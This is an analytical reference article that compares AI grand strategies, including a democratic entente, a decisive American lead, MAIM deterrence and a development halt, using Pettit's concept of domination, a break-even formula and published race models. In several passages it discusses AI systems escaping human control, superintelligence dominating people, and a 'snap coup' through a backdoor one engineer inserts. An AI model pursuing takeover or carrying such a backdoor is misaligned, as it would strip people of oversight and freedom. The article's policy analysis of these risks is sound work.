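# How AI grand strategies weigh domination against war and loss of control

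## What is being traded, and which strategies are compared?

An AI grand strategy is a plan for who should hold power once there is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its aim is to get through the arrival of superintelligence with both peace and freedom intact. The term comes from military history, where "grand strategy" means a state's use of its armies, economy and alliances together for one long-term aim. Company executives, researchers and a former head of Google published several AI grand strategies between 2023 and 2025. The idea that one country must win has also reached the top of the American government, with President Donald Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

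The strategies conflict because reducing one danger can increase another. If one state gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it, the race ends, and perhaps so does the temptation to launch badly tested AI systems to keep up, but everyone else then depends on that state's goodwill. If several powers stay strong enough to hold each other back, none can dominate the rest, but their rivalry continues and could end in war or loss of control over an AI system. Stopping AI development would avoid both problems if it worked, though someone would have to enforce the halt. Proponents of each strategy are usually clear about which danger they fear most. Hardly any say how much of the other dangers they would accept to avoid it.

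Five positions cover most of the ground:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*: a coalition of democracies gains the lead in AI and offers its benefits to countries that join.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June of that year, called for a decisive American lead, with the United States and its allies reaching superintelligence well before China.
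- Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.
- Several authors want states to halt before anyone builds AI that people cannot control. Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 called for a halt by international agreement. Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, quotes Amodei's plan at length in order to reject it, and proposes instead that each country hold such AI back through its own safety standards, out of self-interest, with international coordination to follow.
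- Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in November 2023 for speeding up defensive technologies while keeping power spread across many hands.

### Domination and the kindly master

The terms dominance, dictatorship, hegemony and control overlap in this literature. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, has a narrower idea that makes the plans easier to compare. The *Republicanism* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his formula that a person or group is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Domination means being subject to a power that can interfere in your choices at will, whether or not it does. Non-domination means that nobody holds such unchecked power over a person or people.

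According to Pettit, in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, someone can interfere with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about what the options are, or bluffing. Some of this can happen in secret. Interference is "arbitrary" when it is uncontrolled, which is the term Pettit now prefers because it is clearer. Arbitrary interference need not be random or unjust. A central bank has plenty of discretion, but it must answer for how it uses that discretion, so citizens need not be any less free.

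Philosophers disagree about what sort of control is enough to keep power from being domination. Some hold that effective rules are enough if everyone concerned knows them. Pettit and others think the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now thwart her, but he doesn't dominate her, because he acts on her instructions and answers to her.

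The standard illustration of domination comes from Rome. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit describes a slave whose gentle, gullible master lets the slave do more or less anything. Although nobody interferes with the slave year after year, the Romans and Pettit still consider the slave unfree, because every choice depends on the master's permission. The master might become angry, or die and leave the estate to a nastier heir, and the slave could do nothing about either.

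Pettit finds the same complaint among the American colonists of the 1760s. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but at the same time declared its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Joseph Priestley argued that a power that can make people pay one penny can also make them pay their last penny.

The remedy for domination is to make the master less of a master, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, rather than a nicer one. That means curbing his power or reducing his subjects' dependence on him, and a promise to behave well does neither by itself.

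The main rival view is freedom as non-interference, which holds that you are free to the extent that nobody gets in your way. Pettit traces the first clear statement of this view to Jeremy Bentham. It has some odd results. A slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so keeps out of trouble, becomes freer year by year. A colony that throws off a neglectful empire and sets up its own government, which interferes more, has lost freedom. Many people find that last result hard to accept.

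Defenders of non-interference have a decent reply. They can say that people dislike the kindly master only because he might turn cruel, and that if freedom is measured by how likely interference is, the idea of domination adds nothing. William Paley made an early version of this objection in 1785, and Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have made modern ones. Pettit answers that a master with an exceptionally reliable temper gives his slaves a good deal of security but is still their master.

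Whether that answer is convincing depends partly on intuition, so two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still rank the strategies differently. Someone who cares only about interference will ask how likely the winner of the race is to abuse its power, while Pettit would count the winner's having that power as a loss even if the winner never abuses it.

Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that, in the modern Roman tradition, any amount of domination reduces a person's freedom in some measure. Without degrees there would be little to trade, since every strategy leaves somebody under somebody's power. Domination is not the only thing that matters, either. A community whose fair and well-known rules regulated life down to the tiniest detail would have no master, but most people would hate to live there. The philosopher Niko Kolodny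 goes further and challenges the role that Pettit gives non-domination in thinking about what the state owes its citizens. Pettit's concept is contested, but it suits this comparison because so much depends on what a very strong power could do if it changed its mind, which a count of actual interferences misses.

### From persons to peoples

Pettit extends the idea from persons to peoples. A people consists of the individuals whom a state rules and claims to speak for, and it is free only if it escapes domination from both inside and outside. Citizens must control their own state, because a benevolent despot may protect them very well from one another and still dominate them all. Nor may any stronger state, corporation or international agency hold uncontrolled power over that state. Its holder can use such power without invading, for example by imposing sanctions or threatening to shut the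 country out of a forum it needs. Pettit thinks dominating a corporate body such as a state is bad only because citizens lose control of their government when it must bend to a foreign power. For relations between peoples, Pettit suggests a "straight-talk test", which they pass when their representatives can speak frankly to each other and none has to speak like a supplicant.

This account has a gap. If the harm lies in citizens losing control of their state, then people under an autocracy, who never had control, seem to have no complaint when a foreign power dominates their government. *The Domination of States* (2016), an article on republican theory, disputes Pettit's view that only representative states may claim non-domination abroad. It argues that dominating any state means dominating its people in their basic power to constitute a political order at all. The dispute matters for China,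 the rival that Amodei and Aschenbrenner have most in mind. If only representative states counted, dominating China would count as almost no harm, which would unduly favor a plan that ends with democracies on top. The wider view is therefore safer for a comparison.

### Who dominates whom

Writing on AI and power tends to conflate three relations: state over state, government over its own citizens, and AI over humans. Conquest abroad and repression at home often appear in the same sentence, as when Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarians "could use superintelligence for world conquest, and to enforce total control internally". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei first considers the two separately. AI could free an autocracy from its dependence on human enforcers, who sometimes balk at cruelty. It could also give one country such an edge over others that the contest would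 resemble a war between humans and mice. Together, he writes, these could lead to a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

Hendrycks and colleagues are describing one state dominating others when they write of a "strategic monopoly" on power that would leave "the fate of rivals subject to its will". This is nearly Pettit's definition of domination, though they reach it from nuclear strategy. The winner would not have to be cruel or a dictatorship to fit this description.

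The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination distinguishes *imperium*, a government's domination of its citizens, from *dominium*, domination by private parties. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and AI may remove that check. Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic police force that obeys a single leader and never mutinies. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that worry him and democracies with competitive AI second, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it turning its army on its own people. His list also includes AI companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence, perhaps through a backdoor that one engineer inserted, subverts the existing authorities.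 A private group that did this would become the government, turning *dominium* into *imperium*.

These two relations need separate entries because a strategy can improve one while worsening the other. If a democracy wins outright, its own citizens may keep their courts and elections while all foreigners fall under a power they cannot check. If autocracies and democracies hold each other in balance, no state dominates the world, but people inside the autocracies stay as unfree as before, or become less free as surveillance improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers both relations with the phrase concentration of power "within and between countries".

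AI could also dominate humans. Sparrow, in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument directly to machines. A superintelligence able to interfere in people's choices without reference to their interests would dominate them however well it treated them, just as kind owners still dominate their pets. The usual republican remedies may not work against it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that people can restructure a dominating institution or replace its officials only while they remain capable of monitoring and overriding it. A superintelligence's power would come from the gap in ability between it and people. Professor Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, grants in *Super-AI* that a friendly super-AI may well be bad, but denies that lost freedom would be the reason, as long as the machine sought to give people as much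 freedom as possible.

In the comparison of strategies, AI rule over humans counts as catastrophe, not domination, so that the same event isn't counted twice. If a plan speeds up development and so makes people more likely to lose control of an AI permanently, that risk already counts against it under catastrophe. Counting it again under domination would make the plan look worse, and a halt look better, even though no facts had changed. The drawback is that Sparrow's kindly owner falls into the same category as human extinction if the loss of control is permanent. Anyone who thinks pampered captivity is far better than death will want to split that category.

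*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the same distinction between rule by machines and rule by people, but calls both outcomes a "catastrophe". An artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks, might take over by itself, or it might do exactly what its owners want, in which case they could dominate everyone else. Better control of the AGI makes a machine takeover less likely but doesn't restrain the owners.

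### Outcomes, advantages and catastrophes

An outcome is unipolar when one state, coalition or project holds power that no other can check. It is multipolar when several powers can still check one another, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy". The unipolar extreme is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a definition of a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A unipolar outcome can fall short of that, since a leading coalition might have no equal today but be unable to stop one from emerging later.

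A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to defeat or disarm every rival at acceptable cost. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. Unlike Iraq, the rivals that matter in an AI race have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would overcome even these, with sensors that find submarines and swarms of tiny drones that disable launchers.

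Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage in the sense above. Pettit defines domination as a capacity, as decisive advantage is, so a state with a decisive advantage dominates its rivals as soon as it gains that advantage, even before it threatens anybody.

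Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the worst case, humans permanently lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two other ways to lose control: someone deliberately releases an AI without safeguards, or firms and armies gradually hand over decisions until switching the machines off would be too disruptive. In either case, the AI could be doing exactly what someone asked of it.

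A great-power war is a war between the strongest states, and it counts as a catastrophe when they fight it with weapons of mass destruction. AI could make such a war more likely even if no AI system misbehaves. Analysts since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an AI revolution could leave states unsure who is ahead and afraid of being overtaken. Similar fears have tempted people to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

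Catastrophe here means either a great-power war of mass destruction or a permanent loss of human control to AI. A cyberattack or missile strike on a rival's data centre does not count, though either might start a war that does. The term also excludes terrorism with engineered diseases, which greatly worries both Amodei and Hendrycks and colleagues, and which Amodei thinks could kill millions.

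## How can a price be read off a strategy that never states one?

People often act on a price that they never state. In 1987 the American government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In the states that did so, drivers went only about 2 miles per hour faster, but the fatality rate rose by roughly 35%. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, calculated that 21 of these states had accepted a trade of about 125,000 hours of travel saved per life lost, or $1.54 million per life at the average wage. No legislature had voted on that figure, but a state that accepted the trade must have valued a life, for this purpose, at no more than $1.54 million.

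AI strategies allow a similar inference. Someone who advises a country to seek a decisive advantage must think the resulting domination is worth accepting, and how much domination they can accept depends on how likely they think the other outcomes are. The small model below is this reference's own, and its numbers are meant to illustrate the trade-off, not to forecast outcomes.

### A break-even formula

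A state can either bid for hegemony, meaning unchecked power over everyone else, or abstain. Abstaining covers every alternative, including deterring rivals, halting AI and distributing it widely. A safe future in which no state dominates the others is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Hegemony is worth somewhere below 1, depending on who holds it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
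|---|---|---|
| d | Value lost if one's own side dominates | To be found |
| h | Value lost if a rival dominates | 0.6 |
| cU | Chance of catastrophe if the state bids (U for unipolar) | 0.20 |
| s | Chance that the bid succeeds if there is no catastrophe; if it fails, the rival dominates | 0.8 |
| cP | Chance of catastrophe if the state abstains (P for plural powers) | 0.20 |
| r | Chance that a rival dominates anyway if the state abstains and there is no catastrophe | 0.3 |

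The bid is the better choice when

(1 − cU)(1 − s·d − (1 − s)·h) > (1 − cP)(1 − r·h)

The value of each option is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average value of what follows. With the numbers in the table, abstaining is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.18), or 0.656. The bid is worth 0.8 × (0.88 − 0.8d), which is higher only if d is below 0.075. So anyone who holds these beliefs and still recommends the bid must think that their own side's hegemony would reduce the value of a safe and free future by less than 7.5%. This break-even figure is the implicit price, the most domination that the strategy's supporters can accept, given their beliefs about risk, before the bid stops being the better option.

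The limit is this strict, even though a rival's hegemony would mean a 60% loss, because bidding only cuts the chance of that hegemony from 30% to 20%. The bid fails one time in five, and failure hands power to the rival. Bidding therefore reduces the expected loss from rival hegemony by a tenth of 0.6, or 0.06. It also gives the state an 80% chance of dominating everyone else, so the limit is 0.06 divided by 0.8, or 0.075.

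When the two catastrophe risks are equal, the limit is h(r + s − 1)/s. In this example, the limit is only 0.125 even for someone who considers rule by the rival as bad as catastrophe (h = 1). The limit is zero if the bid is as likely to fail as the rival is to dominate without it. A more pessimistic view of abstaining raises the limit considerably. With h at the example's original value, the limit rises to 0.3 if r is 0.6 instead of 0.3.

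Catastrophe risk matters even more. The next table changes only cU.

| Risk of catastrophe from the bid (cU) | The bid pays only if d is below |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.189 |
| 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 0.26 | No positive value |

Raising the bid's catastrophe risk from 20% to 25% almost eliminates the price. At equal risks, a bid that led to a completely harmless hegemony would be worth 0.704, against 0.656 for abstaining, an advantage of 0.048. The extra five percentage points of risk remove 0.044 of that. A small rise in catastrophe risk nearly cancels the benefit because catastrophe destroys all value, while the bid in this example only somewhat lowers the chance of losing part of it.

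This makes whether cU is above or below cP one of the most important facts in the dispute. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control, which would put cU above cP. They add that a race would undermine liberal democracy, which would also raise d in this model. Someone who expects a clear winner to slow down and test its systems properly would put cU below cP. Two people who both set d at 0.05 would disagree about the bid if one put its risk at 20% and the other at 25%, and no survey or experiment can currently show which figure is right.

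That is a reason to be cautious about any calculation of this kind, whatever its result. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024) ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws the uncertain quantities at random many times and averages the results. To niplav's surprise, racing came out ahead.

Recommending abstention also implies an upper limit on h. If d is 0.1 and everything else is as in the first table, abstaining is better as long as h is below 0.8. Someone who advises restraint but believes that rule by the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction therefore needs to explain why the rival is unlikely to win or why bidding is more dangerous.

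### What the advice does not reveal

A recommendation reveals only an inequality. Ashenfelter and Greenstone could infer that states that raised their speed limits valued a life at no more than $1.54 million, but the true figure might have been far lower. To estimate the value itself, they had to use differences between states in how likely each was to adopt the higher speed limit. Those estimates were mostly below $1.54 million and very imprecise. A handful of AI strategies is too few to attempt this. If the upper bound on d is 0.075, a person who recommends the bid could have a d of 0.07 or zero. It could even be negative if they think the world would be better off with their side in charge than with nobody in charge.

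Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, raises a deeper problem with the idea that preferences are just the rankings implicit in people's choices. According to his *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), preferences determine choices only together with beliefs. In the example, a person with a d of 0.15 who thinks the bid carries a 10% risk will recommend it, and so will a person with a d of 0.05 who puts the risk at 20%. They give the same advice even though the first cares three times as much about domination.

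People also make mistakes, which makes the inference harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied programs that try to infer what people want from what they do. They proved that there is no unique way to split behavior into a goal and a method of planning. Favoring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, since some simple explanations are badly wrong about the goal. An observer has to add assumptions about what counts as good reasoning, and these can't come from observation alone. A strategist who recommends hegemony might care little about domination, think the risks are low, or give advice that doesn't follow from what they believe and want.

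Unlike drivers or the agents in a proof, strategists publish their reasons. Several state probabilities or describe what they fear, so a reader can put those beliefs into the formula and solve for d. The result is only as reliable as the stated beliefs, and an author trying to persuade a government has some reason to exaggerate or understate them.

The answer also depends on who gives it, because the same outcome can count as d for one country and h for another. An American official might think that American hegemony would reduce the world's value by 5%, while a Chinese official might say 60%. Theorists in the republican tradition would expect the second figure to be closer to the truth, because the people who live under a power can't check it.

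An impartial judge might assign the same loss to hegemony whoever holds it, so that d equals h. If the catastrophe risks are also equal, bidding is never the better choice, because it guarantees that somebody dominates, while abstaining only risks it. If the loss from any hegemony is 0.2 and the other numbers are unchanged, a bid must cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below 6% to be the better choice. Much of the case for trying to win therefore rests on the belief that one's own side would do less harm as hegemon than a rival would.

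That belief could be true, but it is hard to quantify. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about rule by the Chinese Communist Party, allows that such a future might give most beings reasonable welfare, but still predicts an enormous loss because moral progress would stall in a civilization that might one day span the universe. Someone who counts welfare could therefore assign this future a small h, while someone who counts what humanity might have become could assign it a very large one, and neither figure would measure domination itself.

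Finally, some people's views cannot be expressed as a price. If someone thinks it is simply wrong to place another people under unchecked power, raising cP from 20% to 90% would make the bid look far better in the formula but would not change their advice. Giving them a very large d would misrepresent their view, because the formula would still accept a small chance of dominating others in exchange for enough extra safety. By contrast, someone who refuses to accept foreign rule on any terms might support a bid however much it raised the risk of catastrophe.

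### Clues in the wording

A strategy's advice alone reveals little about the trade-offs its author would accept, so it helps to check the surrounding text for what the author calls unacceptable, what would change the advice, and who gets a veto.

Calling an outcome unacceptable suggests that an author ranks it last or rules it out altogether. In a passage on arms-control treaties, Aschenbrenner warns that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post from August 2026). He treats falling behind for good as the outcome to avoid, which points to a high h. But authors also use strong words for emphasis, so the wording is weak evidence unless their recommendations match it.

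The conditions that would change an author's advice are better evidence. If lower risk or better verification would change it, the author is weighing things up, and the formula applies. If nothing would, the author may hold a constraint. In the same passage Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because breaking out of it would be too easy and the temptation too great. This objection is about feasibility, so it doesn't show what he would say about a treaty that nobody could break. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (*Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The ban is a trade because it has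 an end condition, although the statement names no acceptable level of risk.

The public buy-in clause also gives somebody a veto, and who holds it shows whose losses count. If a plan needs the consent of the people who would live under a hegemon, they can stop it based on their own view of hegemony. Outsiders' losses count only as much as the winning coalition decides if the plan needs the coalition's consent alone. A veto also directly limits domination, because people who can block a power are to that extent not under its unchecked control.

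### Published models that use numbers

A few researchers have assigned explicit payoffs to winning and losing. Their models show what happens when fear of the rival affects behavior, and how economists and philosophers have valued the loser's position.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", from 0 (no preference about who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as disaster).

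In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium chance of disaster for n teams with enmity e is 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if that is negative. Two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five such teams and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. More information raises the risk. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when teams know no capabilities, 33% when each knows its own, and about 42% when each knows everyone's.

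The break-even formula treats h and the catastrophe risks as separate, which the result about enmity shows to be a weakness. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the more a team dreads its rival's victory, the more safety it gives up to prevent it. A bid for hegemony could therefore raise its own catastrophe risk by frightening the other side, and the size of that increase depends on the rival's h. Promises about how kindly the winner will behave matter for safety as well as for freedom, if rivals believe them.

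In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, from May 2026, states choose between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a loss of control −C, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. C can exceed 1, so catastrophe can outweigh anything a state could win. A racing state gains speed but has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. The other two variables are the frontrunner's lead and the remaining uncertainty about the outcome (σ).

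The 15% comes from surveys of experts, but it isn't calculated from them. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control, and an earlier survey found a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. The 15% lies between these numbers, which come from different questions.

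The values determine which of four "strategic worlds" states are in. The thresholds in this table follow from the paper's formulas with W = 1 (the winner takes all) and σ = 0.1.

| World | What the states do | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, although both might prefer a mutual pause | Evenly matched states, C below about 1.6 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't | Evenly matched states, C from about 1.6 to 8.9 |
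| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Evenly matched states, C above about 8.9 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning a fair contest, C from about 1.4 to 3.6 |

An agreement to pause can hold if loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but pausing alone while the other side races makes sense only if it is about 8.9 times as bad. Lower stakes make both easier, and if W is 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ with W back at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an edge.

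The 15% is only loosely grounded, and a different figure would change both thresholds. A 5% risk would raise the first to about 2.9 but lower the second to about 5.2. The second falls because the model uses the same number to set how much speed a racer gains, so a lower risk also means a smaller gain in speed. Risk and speed may not be so closely linked in real technology.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters, new government safety institutes and polls, such as a 2023 survey in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This is decent evidence of growing worry. But C measures how bad catastrophe is relative to the value of winning, and governments may have come to value winning more over the same period.

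Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, uses a simpler scheme. In the payoff matrix in *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler 2025), two great powers each choose between cooperating on defensive security and seeking domination. If both cooperate, each gets +95. If only one seeks domination, it gets +100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, each gets "±100?", where the question mark stands for deep uncertainty about who would win.

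The 95 is so close to 100 because Drexler expects advanced AI to create such abundance that taking the rival's share would add little. He concedes in a footnote that this counts only material welfare and may leave out "the joys of crushing an adversary". A state that treats the double bid as a gamble between +100 and −100 would have to be more than 97.5% sure of winning to prefer it to cooperation.

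Even so, 100 is more than 95, so a state would still gain by cheating if it were certain that its partner would cooperate and could not stop it. If the uncertain cell averages out near zero, the matrix is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Drexler's solution depends much less on the payoffs than on his engineering forecast that advanced AI could build defenses and verification systems strong enough to make one-sided domination unattainable. He thinks states overlook cooperation mainly because they assume it is infeasible.

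### Does the loser's payoff capture domination?

The three models only partly capture the harm of domination itself. Drexler comes closest, treating subordination as a catastrophic loss and writing that "no state willingly accepts subordination". In the other two models, the loser's payoff combines several things. Roussel and colleagues include in W hostility, the spillovers a loser might enjoy and the speed with which winning turns into military advantage. If a generous winner shared its technology, W would fall towards zero and losing would hardly matter in the model, but Pettit would object that the loser still has a master.

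The limits on the payoffs also matter. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Roussel and colleagues let a rival's victory be worse than disaster, though Armstrong and colleagues mention the possibility before setting it aside. The moratorium model is more restrictive, because the worst safe loss is worth 0 however large C becomes. On a scale from catastrophe at 0 to a safe win at 1, a safe loss can therefore be at most 1/(1 + C) worse than a safe win. That is about 0.38 at C = 1.6 and about 0.10 at C = 8.9. The finding that a moratorium is stable once catastrophe is bad enough is thus equally a finding that it is stable once subordination is mild enough by comparison. A state that considered rule by its rival 60% as bad as catastrophe would have a C of about 0.67 and would race.

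*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organization RAND, models defeat as even milder. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff A, and the other gets a payoff B, which is always positive because the loser can adopt the winner's AI. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. Restraint can be stable when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), where x is the chance that a careful country still beats an accelerating one. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, c must exceed 1.2. If losing meant subordination and B were −10, c would have to exceed 4.

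In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by contrast, losing explicitly means being dominated, but the loser's payoff has no effect on whether an agreement to pause can be stable. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make the agreement stable. The two models differ in what counts as restraint. In the RAND model, both countries keep working at a careful pace and one of them eventually wins, so restraint does not remove the danger of ending up subordinate. In the post, if both sides pause, nobody loses because nobody builds anything.

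Being dominated still matters in the post's model, because a state that pauses might be deceived. Suppose that winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the chance of doom is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a state should pause if it thinks the other side is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing is worth −5, that threshold rises to 71%. A state that fears domination more can still agree to pause, but it needs more trust in the other side, and so better verification.

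In the moratorium model, as in RAND's, one side always ends up ahead, even when both pause, because the pause is temporary and the two sides' chances of winning add up to one. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that some team wins. Of the three models described at length above that give numerical payoffs for winning and losing, only Drexler's includes a lasting outcome in which neither side is on top, the outcome worth 1 in the break-even formula. All three also make a safe victory the winner's best result. They therefore set d at zero or slightly below it, and cannot be used to work out what a winner should give up to avoid dominating others.

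The models also leave out third countries. The moratorium, RAND and Drexler models each have two players, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* are all developers. Most states have no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence. For a country like Brazil or Indonesia, American and Chinese hegemony would both be foreign rule, but possibly of very different quality, so the break-even formula would need a separate h for each.

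## What does the democratic entente accept, and what does it seek to avoid?

Amodei's plan for an entente starts from a fear of autocracies with powerful AI. By "powerful AI" he means a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, quotes him as writing that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate". Amodei wants democracies to have the upper hand, both to keep autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The second aim requires some power over foreign governments, whereas a purely defensive alliance would need only enough strength to avoid defeat.

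### From a lead in chips to an "eternal 1991"

The plan has six steps, which Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain for AI, including advanced chips and the machines that make them.
2. It scales quickly, building more powerful AI as fast as it can.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
4. It uses the resulting lead to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
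5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy.
6. Its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain: they stop competing with democracies, receive the benefits and avoid having to "fight a superior foe".

Amodei compares the coalition's offer to share AI's benefits to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing peaceful nuclear technology. The United States kept its nuclear weapons while it shared reactors and know-how, and Amodei's coalition would likewise keep its military superiority. Countries that accepted the offer might gain medicines and economic growth, but they would have no obvious way to resist if the coalition later changed its mind. If the plan works, the outcome would therefore be unipolar.

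The word "entente" is French for an understanding, and it recalls the alliance of France, Russia and Britain before the First World War. Tegmark attributes its use for AI to Amodei and RAND, and says others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". RAND does not appear to have published a paper that uses the name, but Jason Matheny, its president at the time, helped write a related proposal. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) called on the United States and its partners to prepare a "coalition defense" against threats from AI.

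Amodei hopes that the entente could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies have the upper hand and Francis Fukuyama's vision is realized. The Soviet Union collapsed that year, leaving the United States without an equal, and Fukuyama, an American political scientist, had recently suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. The conditions of 1991 didn't last, because China grew into a rival and Russia returned to autocracy. Amodei initially asks only for a clear lead, "even just a temporary one", but he hopes democracies can turn it into a "durable advantage". Whether the lead lasts matters a great deal for domination, because people under a temporary hegemon can at least wait for its lead to end.

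He also wants democracies to win the "information war" by providing news and AI services that autocracies can't block. This would interfere with foreign governments while loosening their hold over their citizens. North doubts it would work, because authoritarians are good at controlling airwaves and phones.

### The immune system

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about what could go right. In *AI #86*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the essay describes what powerful AI could do if people had already solved alignment and control. Amodei's 2026 essays put more weight on the dangers, including those from democracies themselves.

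In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies second among the threats he considers. He compares them to an immune system because they are needed to fight autocracies but can also turn on the people they protect. He adds that some of the safeguards against this are already eroding in some democracies.

He argues that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions harder to judge, because democracies could legitimately use both to defend themselves. He most fears having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

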